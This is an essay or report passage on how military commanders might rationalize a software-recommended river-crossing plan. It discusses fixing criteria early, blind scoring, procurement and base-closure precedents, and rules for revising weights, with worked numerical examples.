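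The partial return after a week supports a simpler precaution. A brigade may plan for days, and a commander who set the weights on Monday may only half remember them by Thursday. The staff should read the weights back to the commander just before the comparison and print them on the same page as the plans.

### How a leading plan affects the estimates

Evaluators in Uhlmann and Cohen's study had clear descriptions of the applicants, which left them little room to misjudge anyone's qualifications. Casualties from a crossing are uncertain, and an officer could honestly estimate 28 or 40 for Plan A. So if setting criteria early stops officers from choosing criteria that suit a favored plan, the estimates leave them the most room to favor it.

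People don't have to be dishonest to justify a favored plan. In experiments in the 1990s, the decision researcher J. Edward Russo and colleagues gave people information about two options one piece at a time. After each piece, people reported which option was ahead and which one the new information supported. They tended to read each piece as supporting the option already in the lead, a bias the researchers called distortion. Later experiments found the same tendency among professional auditors and salespeople, so training doesn't seem to remove it.

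In those experiments, people usually needed a few pieces of information before one option took the lead. With a ranked list, Plan A leads before the commander has read anything. Suppose a weather report then forecasts fog, which would hide Plan A's vehicles from enemy observers but also slow them down. An officer who thinks of Plan A as the leader may lower its casualty estimate without raising its time estimate.

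People's values also shift as they decide. In a 2004 study, Dan Simon, Daniel Krawczyk and Keith Holyoak had people rate features of job offers, such as salary and commute, and choose between two offers. Their ratings drifted toward whatever supported the offer they came to favor. Recording the weights early keeps the written weights from drifting this way, but by the end the commander may sincerely believe they are wrong.

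Small shifts in the estimates add up. The made-up numbers in the table below show four estimates changed by 10 to 15 percent each, all in Plan A's favor.

| Estimate | Original | After the shift | Points gained by Plan A relative to Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A's casualties | 40 | 36 | 8.0 |
| Plan A's displaced residents | 4,500 | 4,000 | 3.6 |
| Plan B's casualties | 20 | 23 | 6.0 |
| Plan B's displaced residents | 3,100 | 3,500 | 2.9 |
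| **Total** | | | **20.4** |

Plan A now wins, though only just, and no single change would look suspicious to a reviewer.

Checking the numbers can also favor Plan A if the commander checks only the ones they dislike. Suppose officers' estimates of Plan A's casualties average 40, which is correct, but typically vary by about 10 either way. The commander finds 40 hard to believe and asks three more officers. If the commander then uses the lowest of the four figures, it will average just under 30, enough to bring the plans level even though all four officers answered honestly. To prevent this, a staff that estimates one plan again should also re-estimate the others and use the average for each.

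Predicting the outcome in advance may also help. In Ebersole's earlier experiments, people either predicted their score on a hard anagram test before taking it or reported afterwards what they would have predicted. Those who predicted in advance were further off and changed their opinion of their own verbal ability more. Their predictions left a bigger gap between what they expected and what happened, which they found harder to ignore. Memory did not explain the difference.

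Before any plan appears, a staff officer could ask the commander how many casualties to expect from a good crossing. A commander who said 25 will notice that Plan A's estimate of 40 is higher, while one who never gave a number may feel they had expected about 40. The anagram test was about people's own abilities, so applying it to plans is a guess, but it adds only one question to the interview.

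### Scoring without knowing the favorite

Medical researchers often don't let the people who assess patients know which treatment each patient received, so that their hopes for a drug can't affect their assessments. A staff could similarly hide which plan the software recommends from the officers who estimate casualties, hours, displacement and supplies.

Someone who won't be estimating anything would remove the ranking, the scores and the software's reasons from the plans, give the plans neutral names and shuffle their order. The reasons must be removed because people can absorb a machine's arguments without noticing. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, about 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with help from a language model set to favor one side. Those who had the model's help tended to argue for its side and to lean that way in a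 survey afterwards.

It would also help to divide the work by criterion, so that one officer estimates casualties for every plan, another estimates hours, and so on. Army staffs already assign criteria to the officers who know each field, so this takes little reorganization. The four small shifts in the table would also be harder to produce, since at least two officers would have to lean toward Plan A independently.

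The estimators shouldn't see the weights either. An officer who knows them can work out that Plan A wins if its casualties fall below 30, and may then ask whether 29 is realistic instead of how many casualties are likely. The staff can calculate that threshold after the estimates are in, when it helps show how close the plans are. If the estimate is 31, the commander should treat the plans as nearly equal, and if it is 45, more argument about casualties is probably pointless.

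The staff can test whether the blinding worked by asking the estimators, once they have finished, to guess which plan the software ranked first. If it worked and there were two plans, they should be right about half the time. A few guesses from one small staff won't reveal much, but a headquarters that collects them over several exercises will learn whether its method hides the ranking. A plan's content can reveal its ranking. The software might describe its top-ranked plan in more detail, for example, and an officer who has used it for months may recognize that.

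Hiding the commander's favorite is much harder. Staff officers learn what their commander likes, and if the commander is known to favor speed, they can guess that Plan A is the favorite without seeing a ranking. The commander can help by not commenting on the plans until the estimates are in. A commander who has already drawn a plan on the map during mission analysis can't hide that preference afterward.

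Blind scoring also takes people and time. The staff can't estimate 300 plans by hand, so the software has to narrow them down first, and blind scoring won't remove any bias from that step. To check for such bias, the staff could score a few lower-ranked plans along with the top ones. If one of those does well, the software probably used poor estimates or priorities that differ from the commander's. Under fire, a commander will probably have time for an independent estimate of only one number. Casualties are the best choice here because they have the heaviest weight and the most uncertain estimates.

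### When the machine also supplies the estimates

Blind scoring doesn't independently check the software's ranking if the scorers use the software's estimates. Suppose the software estimates 28 casualties for Plan A and ranks it first partly for that reason. The staff removes the ranking, shuffles the plans and applies the commander's weights to the software's estimates, and Plan A wins by 0.66 to 0.64. The staff has only repeated the software's calculation with slightly different weights, but the result looks like independent confirmation to the commander.

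The officers therefore need to make their estimates from the description of the plan, including its routes, units and timings, before they see the software's figures. Comparing the two sets afterwards is useful even when the officers are no more accurate than the software, because the staff can use a gap, such as 28 against 40, to find assumptions to check. The software may have assumed that smoke would cover the far bank all morning, while an officer who knows the local wind did not.

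Errors that apply equally to every plan do less harm than errors that favor some plans. Suppose the software underestimates all casualties by 30 percent, predicting 28 for Plan A and 14 for Plan B. Plan B still wins, by 0.69 to 0.66, and the plans would tie only if the software underestimated both casualty figures by half. But underestimating only Plan A's casualties by 30 percent is enough to reverse the choice. A headquarters that tests its software against exercise results should therefore check both the average error and whether the errors are larger for some kinds of plan, such as fast assaults, or for the plans the software ranks first. A uniform error still matters for other decisions, such as whether to cross at all.

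Software also makes it easy to ask again. A colonel who wants a fourth opinion from the staff has to ask an officer, who will remember the request. Rerunning an estimate takes a click, and a program built on a language model, or on a simulation with random events, may give a different answer each time. If its estimates for Plan A center on 40 and typically vary by about 5, the lowest of 30 runs will average about 30. Logging every run would make this visible, and requiring the staff to use the average of all runs would prevent it.

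A staff officer is also responsible for the estimates they provide. A colonel who wants the logistics officer to lower a number has to ask, and the officer can refuse or put an objection on record. When software produces the number, nobody has to defend it, and the commander can adopt it without persuading anyone. It would help to make one officer answerable for each figure, including those from software.

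### What officers might do differently

No published trial seems to have tested whether officers who commit to criteria early are less likely to justify the plan a machine recommends. The experiments by the Air Force, DARPA and Thunholm all measured other things.

Some of the evidence from hiring, research and consumer choices probably applies to commanders, because the experiments all involve an ambiguous standard and a favorite, and a commander choosing between river crossings has both. High stakes alone are unlikely to solve the problem. In Ebersole's child care experiment, actual parents, who had already made the choice for their own children, let their prior beliefs affect how they judged the evidence about as much as people who only expected to have children did. Choosing child care is very different from choosing a river crossing, but the result counts against the idea that people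 reason more fairly when the outcome matters to them.

Other differences could make commanders either less or more likely than the participants in these experiments to justify a favorite. A commander has a staff that can object, which the participants didn't, but that staff depends on the commander for promotion and may supply the justifications. Commanders also know far more about crossings than the participants knew about hiring police chiefs, and that expertise gives them more good reasons to choose from, including reasons for a favorite.

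A trial would be easy to design. All the officers would get the same river crossing and the same two plans, but half would see Plan A marked as the software's first choice and half would see Plan B marked. Half of each group would give their criteria and weights before seeing the plans, and the rest afterwards. Among the officers who answer afterwards, any difference in weights between the Plan A and Plan B groups would directly measure rationalization, because the mark is unrelated to the officers' own priorities.

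Officers who give their weights before either plan is marked can't show that difference, so the researchers would have to look at their choices and estimates. If these officers still choose the marked plan more often, or estimate fewer casualties for it, the pressure has moved from the weights to another part of the decision. Another group could use estimates made by people who don't know which plan is marked, to show how much of that effect blinding removes.

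The officers should not know what the trial is testing. Male evaluators in the repeated hiring study may have favored women because they were afraid of looking sexist, and officers who suspect a test of automation bias could reject the marked plan to look independent. Commanders in a real headquarters could also reject the software's top-ranked plan to prove a point after enough training on the dangers of software, and their choice would still be determined by the ranking.

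Expert opinion is not a reliable substitute for running the trial. Before the results of the hiring study were known, Tierney and colleagues asked 194 forecasters, mostly researchers, to predict them. Of these, 184 expected male evaluators to discriminate against women. On average, the forecasters predicted a gap of 0.36 standard deviations in favor of male candidates, but the study found a gap of 0.13 in favor of female candidates.

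## Laws that fix criteria before the choices are known

Nobody has run such a trial with officers, but US law requires the government to set criteria early in two other kinds of decision, and both leave a public record. Before a federal agency receives offers for a negotiated purchase, it must tell bidders how it will judge them. The Pentagon had to publish its criteria for the 2005 round of base closures before it named any bases.

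### What an agency must tell bidders

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Evaluation factors and significant subfactors* (2026) requires a solicitation, the document that invites offers, to state every factor and significant subfactor that will affect the award, and their relative importance. Evaluators then judge the offers on those factors. A losing bidder who suspects that the evaluators used a different factor can file a protest with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

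Suppose the Army wants to buy a portable bridge, and the solicitation lists assembly time, load capacity and price as the evaluation factors. One company offers a bridge that fits on half as many trucks as its rivals' bridges. The evaluators like this, but the solicitation doesn't mention trucks. They could argue that a bridge on fewer trucks goes up sooner, so the advantage counts under assembly time. If that argument fails, the agency has to amend the solicitation to count the truck advantage, so that the other companies can change their offers. *Part IV—Representations and instructions* (Federal Acquisition Regulations System, 2015), part of the health department's purchasing rules, states that "only a formal amendment to a solicitation can change the evaluation factors."

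The health department also divides the work. The office that needs the product writes the technical factors and indicates their weight, and a contracting officer puts them into the solicitation. In a headquarters, the commander would fill the role of that office, and the staff officer who records the criteria would fill the role of the contracting officer.

Publishing the factors restrains the evaluators. It also helps the government get the kinds of proposals it wants, shows companies what to emphasize and helps them decide whether to bid, according to O'Reilly's *Establishing the Relative Importance of Evaluation Factors and Subfactors*, a chapter from a handbook for buyers. Keeney similarly wanted people to use objectives to shape options as well as rank them.

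Companies that know the factors will also write their offers to score well on them, as planning software might. The regulation gives agencies a partial defense by letting them withhold the rating method. A company may know that assembly time matters most without knowing how many minutes earn the top rating. This is close to telling the software to keep residents in their homes without revealing how the staff will count them.

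### How much the published factors settle

An agency has broad discretion over which factors to use and how important each one is, but it must consider quality in every competition and price in nearly all of them. It doesn't have to publish numerical weights, but it must at least state whether the non-price factors combined are significantly more important than price, approximately equal to it or significantly less important.

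That statement can leave the winner undecided. Suppose the Army receives two bids for its bridge and scores each from 0 to 1 on quality and on price, where a higher price score means a cheaper bridge. Bid X gets 0.9 for quality and 0.3 for price, and Bid Y gets 0.6 and 0.8. In a weighted sum, X wins only if quality has more than 62.5 percent of the weight. An agency that called quality "significantly more important" could defend a weight of 60 percent, which makes Y the winner, or 70 percent, which makes X the winner.

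The Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly closes this gap in its own purchases. If it uses numerical weights, it must print them in the solicitation. It may leave some factors unweighted, such as conflicts of interest and "go/no go" factors, which an offer either passes or fails. These resemble the legal limits that a staff checks before scoring plans.

The rule for combining the factors matters as much as the weights. The Department of Transportation's *Class Deviation No. 2026-15 from the Federal Acquisition Regulation*, a memo on recent changes to the regulation, lists four approaches an agency can choose from when preparing a solicitation. The table applies three of them to the same two bids, leaving out phased acquisitions.

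| Approach | What happens to price | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Tradeoff, with 60 percent of the weight on quality | Evaluators weigh it against quality | Y, by 0.68 to 0.66 |
| Tradeoff, with 70 percent of the weight on quality | Evaluators weigh it against quality | X, by 0.72 to 0.66 |
| Lowest price technically acceptable | It decides among the bids that are good enough | Y, if its quality passes |
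| Highest technically rated with a fair and reasonable price | It only has to be fair | X, if its price passes |

A commander's record can have the same gap. If the staff writes down that casualties come first but not whether that means a heavy weight, a limit or a tiebreaker, someone can choose the meaning after seeing the plans.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation is changing. An April 2025 executive order told officials to keep only what statutes or sound purchasing require. The Department of Transportation's memo lists the statute on evaluation factors among the requirements that remain. Military contracting officers have used the rewritten rules since March 16, 2026, under the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 15* (2026). The government has proposed making the rewrite permanent with some notable changes, according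 to the law firm blog Inside Government Contracts.

The rewrite still sets the criteria early but loosens a later step. Officials used to negotiate on "all of the most highly rated proposals". They now negotiate on the group that the contracting officer considers "best suited for further negotiation", a choice tied less closely to the ratings and so to the published factors. The officer may also hold further talks with one company and not the others. An official who favors a bid now has somewhat more room to help it without changing the criteria.

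### Criteria for closing bases

Base closures involve fewer choices but are more political, since a town that loses its base can lose much of its economy. The Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* explains that legal thresholds have limited the president's power to close major bases since 1977. Congress has instead authorized occasional rounds in which the secretary of defense submits a list of proposed closures and an independent commission reviews it. There have been five rounds, in 1988, 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005.

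For the 2005 round of base closures, Congress required the Pentagon to set its selection criteria before choosing bases. The dates below come mainly from *The 2005 Base Closure and Realignment Process*, an account by the BRAC Commission, which reviewed the Pentagon's choices.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 15, 2002 | The secretary of defense starts the Pentagon's study |
| December 23, 2003 | The Pentagon publishes draft criteria for public comment |
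| February 12, 2004 | It publishes the final criteria, with no changes |
| March 15, 2005 | Last day to revise the plan for the future force or the list of bases |
| May 13, 2005 | The Pentagon recommends closures and other changes |
| September 8, 2005 | Deadline for the commission's report |

The first four of the eight criteria made up "military value": what a base contributes to the force's missions, the state of its land and buildings, its ability to take in more troops in an emergency, and its running costs. The other four were the costs and savings of a closure, its effect on the local economy, the ability of nearby communities to support the troops, and its environmental impact. The law required military value to be the primary consideration, but the criteria had no numerical weights.

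Congress also changed the criteria after the Pentagon published them. The Department of the Army (2005) reports that Congress added "surge", a sudden expansion of the force, to the third criterion. In response, the Army made sure it could find training land for five more combat brigades. Its proposed closures gave up only about 1.5 percent of its maneuver land.

Since the Pentagon hadn't recommended anything yet, nobody could have added surge to rescue a base from the list. But everyone involved knew which bases existed, and anyone could guess that a surge requirement would favor large ones with spare land. Like a commander who already has a plan in mind, the people who set the criteria had some idea of which bases would gain, even though they didn't know the scores.

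### Ninety-seven installations and forty attributes

Each service had to define measures for the four military value criteria. The Army chose 40 attributes and scored 97 installations on them, 87 of its own posts and 10 leased sites. It had used a different system in 1995.

| | 1995 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 57 in all, with 12 to 23 used for any one category | 40, used for every installation |
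| Comparison | Within 13 categories, such as depots and ports | One ranking from 1 to 97 |
| Weights | Military judgment, starting from the criteria | Expert judgment, starting from the attributes |
| Focus | Mostly current use | Current and possible future use |

The Army made these changes after outside criticism. The RAND Corporation, a research organization, pointed out that an installation could survive the 1995 system merely because the Army needed its category. A separate Army study estimated that comparing bases only within categories had reduced the possible savings by more than 30 percent. A single list made it harder to protect a base by choosing what to compare it with.

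RAND also considered the 1995 weights too subjective, because the Army had set the criteria weights first, without a repeatable analysis. In 2005 the Army reversed the order. Experts weighted the attributes and matched each to the criteria it supported, and the attribute weights then determined the weight of each criterion.

This made each weight easier to trace, but it meant nobody directly decided how much the published criteria mattered relative to each other. Suppose eight attributes about land and two about running costs get 5 points each. Running costs then have 10 of the 50 points, or 20 percent. If the experts add two more cost attributes at 5 points each, the share rises to a third, although nobody has argued that costs matter more. This is the splitting problem again, one level up. A commander who weights the ends first avoids it, but the weights are then harder to justify in detail.

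The rest of the method was the additive model, with weights from the swing weight matrix. *Use of Decision Analysis in the Army Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC)* (Ewing, Tarantino and Parnell, 2006) presents the model as an instructive example of the method. Parnell's department at West Point helped prepare the Army's technical account, so the paper is an insider account.

One of the paper's contributions is a way to build scales for attributes that depend on each other. For example, the Army's measure of airspace combines how high aircraft may fly with the size of the area beneath, because a high ceiling over a tiny plot is of little use for training. Scoring the two separately and adding the scores would have given such a plot too much credit.

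Other definitions were more open to dispute. The Army wanted to measure what a post could do in future, but it scored the potential to mobilize reserve troops by the number of soldiers who had mobilized there over 15 years. A post that had been busy would score well even if the reserves no longer needed it. The measure of cooperation with other services combined a post's budget with the share of its money that came from outside the Army, which doesn't directly show how much soldiers and sailors train together. The list also included local crime, housing, doctors per resident and whether soldiers' families paid in-state college tuition.

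None of this broke the law. The published criteria included "mission capabilities" and "readiness", and the Army could argue that a soldier with an unhappy family is more likely to quit. But someone reading the eight criteria in February 2004 could not have known that college tuition would affect a base's score.

The Army protected the numbers more carefully. People who supplied information had to certify that it was accurate and complete to the best of their knowledge, and the Army's auditors checked the data and the calculations. With the weights fixed, the easiest way left for a commander to help a favorite was to change a score, and someone would have had to sign for that change.

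### From the ranking to the list of closures

Fort Bliss in Texas ranked first and a leased law school in Virginia ranked last. The Army then used a second model to choose which installations to keep, by finding the set with the highest total military value that could still house and train the planned force. That set included some low-ranked installations, such as Tripler, a hospital in Hawaii that ranked 87th, because the Army needed what they did.

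The Army used this set, which it called a portfolio, as a starting point. It added military judgment to the results and applied the last four criteria to possible moves only after working those moves out. Some recommendations went against both models.

| Installation | Military value rank | In the model's portfolio? | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Monmouth, New Jersey | 50 | Yes | Close |
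| Fort McPherson, Georgia | 51 | Yes | Close |
| Rock Island Arsenal, Illinois | 53 | No | Receive an Army headquarters |
| Detroit Arsenal, Michigan | 74 | No | Become a joint center for ground vehicles |

There were reasons for each of these. For example, the recommendations moved Fort McPherson's main headquarters close to the commanders it worked with, and the Army had warned that a place in the portfolio "did not assure retention". Because the Army published the ranks, anyone can see where people used judgment to override the score and ask why. The same would be true if a commander recorded weights that favor Plan B and then chose Plan A.

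Most of the sites recommended for closure never received a score. The Army owned more than 4,000 reserve facilities and decided that its model would be useless for them, because the model gave credit for training land and ranges that small reserve centers don't have. The Army instead assessed these facilities against the four military value criteria in a separate process, with help from the states. The Pentagon recommended closing 22 of the 97 scored installations, including seven leases, and 176 reserve centers. It expected the states to close another 211 of their own sites. The broad criteria applied to both groups, but the 40 attributes suited only the scored installations. Similarly, if software generated a kind of plan that the staff hadn't imagined, such as persuading the enemy to leave the far bank, the commander's ends might still apply while the staff's measures no longer worked.

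### How reviewers and critics judged it

GAO called the draft criteria generally sound and more specific on military value than those of earlier rounds, but worried that they might not capture the full cost of restructuring or of cleaning up polluted sites. It gave Congress these comments in March 2004, a month after the Pentagon had made the criteria final but more than a year before the recommendations.

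The commission could reject a recommendation only if it "deviated substantially" from the criteria or from the plan for the future force. Adding a base to the list was harder, requiring seven of the nine commissioners' votes, a public hearing and a chance for the secretary of defense to respond. The commission considered eight additions, compared with 72 in 1993. A test of substantial deviation holds both sides to the published criteria, but it is only as strict as those criteria. The eight criteria were broad and had no weights, so a recommendation had to be quite far off before anyone could show that it deviated.

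The Lexington Institute, a policy research group, made a similar point in a 2005 brief, arguing that the Pentagon's way of valuing bases was "far more subjective than policymakers are willing to admit". It expected communities to use this weakness to defend their bases, and gave Watervliet Arsenal in New York as an example. The brief was written to help with such arguments, but the Army's record supports part of its claim, since experts chose the attributes and weights and senior officials could overrule the result.

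Reviewers also need the working papers. The law gave the Pentagon seven days to hand over the information behind its recommendations, but according to the BRAC Commission, it withheld much of the data, minutes and analysis as classified or sensitive until June 17, five weeks after it published the list. Until then, communities could read the criteria and the conclusions but could not check much of the evidence and analysis connecting them.

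Even so, the Army kept using the approach. When it had to decide in 2012 where to disband ten combat brigades, it again scored its installations on military value, according to GAO, and also considered strategy, construction costs and communities' views.

It is hard to know how much bias the early criteria prevented, because there is no comparable set of contracts or base closures decided without them. Their clearest effect was to limit the arguments officials could use. Evaluators who like a bid have to connect it to a stated factor, and the Pentagon had to defend each closure by criteria it had published 15 months earlier. Both systems let officials define the measures and had to rely on certification, audits and protests to check the scores.

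### What commanders can't borrow

The base closure study took two and a half years to reach the commission, but the Pentagon needed only seven weeks to get from the draft criteria to the final version, partly because it followed the criteria of earlier rounds closely. Collecting data, scoring and building recommendations took most of the rest. Interviewing a commander would likewise take less time than making independent estimates for every plan.

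The Pentagon could freeze its plan for the future force two months before it made its recommendations, but a commander may have only hours and faces an enemy who can change the problem. If the enemy moves artillery onto a ridge overnight, the commander may have a good reason to revise a range or a weight immediately, and it would make no sense to send out a formal amendment and wait for replies.

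Commanders also have a reason for secrecy that agencies lack. An agency gets better offers by publishing its factors, but an enemy who learned that a commander would give up almost anything to avoid casualties could threaten a few deadly ambushes and hope to keep the brigade from crossing the river.

Contracting rules protect bidders as well as the public. A company that spent months on an offer can fairly complain if the agency changes the evaluation factors afterwards. A commander choosing between plans has no bidders to treat fairly, so changing the criteria before a crossing is wrong only if it leads to a worse decision or hides the real reason for one. A headquarters therefore doesn't need the full formality of a solicitation.

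A headquarters that fixes its criteria in advance lacks the people who enforce such laws. Losing bidders look for unstated factors because they have money at stake, and towns trying to keep a military base check the Pentagon's data line by line. No one in a headquarters has a similar reason to defend a particular plan, unless the commander assigns an officer to argue for it. The commander also sets the criteria and may lawfully change them, whereas the Pentagon answered to a commission and to Congress on base closures.

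In purchasing, agencies may show companies a draft of the solicitation and hear their objections before committing to it. A headquarters staff could do similar preparation in peacetime by testing its definitions of "displaced" and "open" on old exercises to find the loopholes. It could then reuse those definitions from one operation to the next, as the closure criteria were reused from round to round, leaving only the ranges, the weights and any new ends to be set for each operation. But a commander given a familiar list may approve it without thinking about the town in front of the brigade.

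## Changing the criteria after the plans arrive

Plan B, the slower crossing, turns out to send supply trucks down the only road to the town's hospital, where they would block ambulances for two days. If the headquarters banned changes to the recorded criteria, the staff would have to keep recommending Plan B, by 0.64 to 0.56, even though the scores leave out ambulance access, which the commander cares about.

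Suppose the staff instead adds a fifth criterion, the number of hours ambulances can't use the road, ranging from 48 to zero. The commander gives that swing 30 points, more than supply (20) and less than displacement (50). Plan A's trucks use another road, so Plan A gets all 30 points and Plan B gets none. Plan A now wins, 170 points to 160. The commander has learned something true that reverses the choice, but the record would look the same if the commander had wanted Plan A all along.

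The U.S. Army's FM 6-0 advises commanders to avoid changing their guidance "unless a significantly changed situation requires major revisions". The manual's reason is that frequent small changes waste time by keeping the staff adjusting the plan and disrupting the rest of the planning. This advice covers guidance in general and comes from a passage on planning in a hurry, in a chapter that the Army replaced in 2022.

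Software weakens this reason for leaving guidance alone. It can rescore every plan instantly, so a small change makes little work for the staff, although subordinate units that have begun preparing may still have to redo their preparations. But a commander who can change weights so easily can keep changing them until the favorite wins, which is another reason to leave guidance alone. The Army's condition is also too strict for the hospital, where the commander's understanding has changed but the situation hasn't, since the road was always on the map.

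### Learning or rationalizing

Researchers who study how people judge language model outputs have the same trouble telling good changes in criteria from bad ones. Users of EvalAssist, a grading tool described in *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), may write criteria that depend on the outputs they have seen. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), some themes in people's criteria became less prominent once they began reviewing outputs, perhaps because concrete examples narrowed their attention. The researchers couldn't tell how much of this was the criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues described and how much was a response to those particular outputs.

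A staff officer can ask three questions about a proposed change. They are a reasoned suggestion, and no headquarters appears to have tested them.

One test of a new criterion is whether the commander can give the reason for it without naming a plan. "Residents who stay in the town should still get medical care" passes, but "Plan A keeps clear of the hospital" doesn't. Careful wording is enough to pass this test, so the officer should also ask why the new criterion is important. For example, a commander who wants to add surprise might answer that it would save lives and speed up the crossing, which the casualty and time scores already count.

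The officer can test a proposed change by asking whether the commander would still accept it if it hurt the favored plan. Suppose someone proposes to count residents as displaced only if they spend more than one night away, a definition that put Plan A narrowly ahead in the earlier example. The officer can ask whether the commander would accept it if Plan B's residents were the ones who went home the next morning. A quick yes is weak evidence because people overstate their open-mindedness, as Lilley and Wheaton's participants did, so the officer learns more if the commander hesitates.

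One test of a change is whether new information supports it. If the division reports that its main body will reach the river at hour 30 instead of hour 48, opening the crossing earlier is worth more, and anyone can check the message. A commander's feeling that speed matters more than it did this morning can't be checked this way. This test is the hardest to get around, but an honest commander can also fail it by changing the criteria or weights after thinking harder about the same facts.

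Agreement among the staff is weaker support for changing the criteria than it seems. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows* draws on Koçak's model of belief change, in which people who process the same signal tend to shift in the same direction because they all start from its most obvious features. Six officers who have read the same top-ranked plan may therefore all conclude that speed deserves more weight. It would be more useful to give the written reason for the change to one officer who hasn't seen any plans and ask whether it makes sense.

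The officer can also check whether the commander's standards have changed. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated ideas from an AI system in two waves, and rated the same control idea both times. The researchers subtracted any rise in a person's rating of the control idea from that person's second-wave ratings of the AI's ideas, so that more generous judging wouldn't make the system look better. Similarly, a commander could rate an invented crossing that is fast but causes many casualties, once during the interview and again after reading the plans. If the rating rises from 40 to 60, the commander has come to value speed more or to mind casualties less, and the officer can ask why.

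### A procedure for revising the record

The steps below combine existing practice with some that are only reasoning.

| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Record the first criteria, with the time and the author | Army doctrine for the content, reasoning for the time and author |
| Show the commander some of the plans | Adapted from EvalAssist |
| Write down the proposed change and its reason before rescoring | Reasoning, with a parallel in purchasing rules |
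| Have a named person approve the change | Army doctrine for the commander's approval, reasoning for a second signature |
| Show the results under both sets of criteria | Extended from the Army's sample matrix |
| Ask for new plans if the criteria have changed materially | Reasoning |

The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) provides a useful form for the first record. It lists a short title, a definition, a unit of measure, a benchmark (the level that counts as good) and a formula, such as "less is better", for each criterion. The example for casualties counts those "taken during the entire operation" and sets the benchmark at 136. With that definition, nobody can later decide to stop counting when the first vehicle gets across. The form has no field for a range, or for who set the benchmark and when, so the staff has to add these. The Army also lists four ways to set a benchmark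 and considers averaging the options the worst, because it repeats the comparison between plans. If software generates the plans, an averaged benchmark would also change every time the program added one.

EvalAssist lets users refine their criteria before applying them on a larger scale. A headquarters could do the same by showing the commander five unranked plans out of 300, one of each kind, and settling any changes to the criteria before it scores the rest. The commander could still change the criteria to favor one of those five, but not to favor any of the 295 plans they haven't seen.

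Writing down the reason for a new weight before rescoring matters more with software than on paper. If the screen has a slider for each weight, the commander can move the one for time until Plan A comes out on top and then think of a reason for that weight. A headquarters needs less paperwork than an agency amending a solicitation. A line or two giving the reason and the time of the entry is enough, as long as it is written before anyone moves the slider.

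The commander approves the change, since nobody else can decide what the commander values. A second officer should confirm that the reason for the change came before the new scores, and should be free to record an objection. The chief of staff is a poor choice for this role because he or she drafts the weights. An officer from the red team, a section in some headquarters that gives the commander an independent look at the alternatives, is a better choice.

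The Army's sample matrix shows weighted and unweighted totals side by side, and the staff can use the same layout to compare totals under the old and new criteria. For the crossing, it would show Plan B ahead by 0.64 to 0.56 under the old criteria and Plan A ahead by 0.61 to 0.57 under the new ones, with the hospital as the only difference. The Army's FM 6-0 has the chief of staff point out at the decision briefing how the war game changed each plan. The briefing's outline has no line for changes to the criteria, so the staff should add one.

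Rescoring isn't enough when the criteria have changed materially, because the software wrote the existing plans without accounting for the hospital. Suppose the staff asks for new plans, and the software returns a version of Plan B in which engineers first lay a track for the trucks around the hospital. The crossing opens three hours later, at hour 57, and ambulances can use the road throughout. This plan gets 185 points, against 170 for Plan A and 160 for the original Plan B. If the staff had only rescored the original plans, the brigade would have chosen Plan A, with 20 more casualties, to keep the road open for ambulances, which the new plan does with a three-hour delay.

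If the commander asks for new plans after adding a criterion, they also have less to gain by adding one to justify a plan they already prefer. A commander who adds a criterion about the hospital to favor Plan A gains nothing if the software can revise Plan B to meet it.

A new goal, limit or definition should always count as a material change. It can also make a rejected plan worth reconsidering. Plan E, for example, lost to Plan A on the original four criteria but might do better on the fifth. If the software used the old weights to search for plans, it should search again when a weight changes. If it returned every plan that no other plan beats outright, new weights only change the order of the list.

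Each batch of plans could prompt another change to the criteria and another batch. The commander can decide beforehand to allow only one such round, with exceptions for news from outside the headquarters. Fixed times for revision would help too. According to the U.S. Army's *Planning*, an article on common planning failures, commanders should give guidance when the order arrives, refine it after mission analysis and refine it again before their own order becomes final, though not all of them do. By the final refinement, the commander has seen the plans. A change proposed at a scheduled review is less suspicious than one proposed right after the commander's preferred plan loses.

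### How large a change of mind Plan A needs

Sensitivity analysis means changing one input to a calculation to find out when the answer changes. Take the original four criteria again, with 0.32 of the weight on time. Let w be the weight on time, and shrink the other three in proportion as it rises. On those three criteria together, Plan A averages 0.412 and Plan B averages 0.765. The totals are then:

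Plan A = 0.875w + 0.412(1 − w)

Plan B = 0.375w + 0.765(1 − w)

The two plans score equally when w is about 0.41, the flip point for time, and Plan A wins above that. In the commander's points, reaching the flip point means raising time from 80 to 120, the same increase found earlier. The table gives the flip point for each criterion when only that one changes.

| Criterion | Recorded points (weight) | Points (weight) at which Plan A catches Plan B |
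|---|---|---|
| Own casualties | 100 (0.40) | 50 (0.25) |
| Hours until open | 80 (0.32) | 120 (0.41) |
| Residents displaced | 50 (0.20) | None, because Plan B wins even at zero |
| Days of supply left | 20 (0.08) | None, because Plan B wins even at zero |

A commander may not know whether 0.41 is a big step from 0.32. The change is clearer in points, because the commander put casualties first, and at the flip point time is worth a fifth more than casualties. It is clearer still as an exchange rate. To prefer Plan A, the commander would have to accept one more casualty to save 48 minutes or less, instead of the recorded 72. The officer can ask whether the commander would accept that. A commander who says no has no reason to choose Plan A unless the estimates are wrong or a criterion is missing.

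Changing one weight at a time makes the choice look more secure than it is. If the weight on time rises by a quarter, to 100, and the weight on casualties falls by a quarter, to 75, the two plans tie, though neither change alone would produce a tie.

With Plans D and F from the longer list included, the very cautious Plan F wins if time gets less than about 44 points. Plan B wins from 44 to 96, Plan D from 96 to about 122, and Plan A above that. The switch at 96 hardly matters, because Plan D is almost the same as Plan B. The commander's 80 could therefore be wrong by 35 points in either direction and the brigade would still cross in much the same way. A staff that knows this can spend its time checking the casualty estimates rather than the weights.

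Someone who wants Plan A could also use the flip point to choose a weight that makes it win, so the commander should write down the new weight before seeing the flip point. If the commander proposes 90, the choice stays the same, and the staff can record the change and move on. If the commander proposes 125, the plans are close to a tie, and the second officer should closely examine the reason for the change.

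### Plans in seconds, questions in minutes

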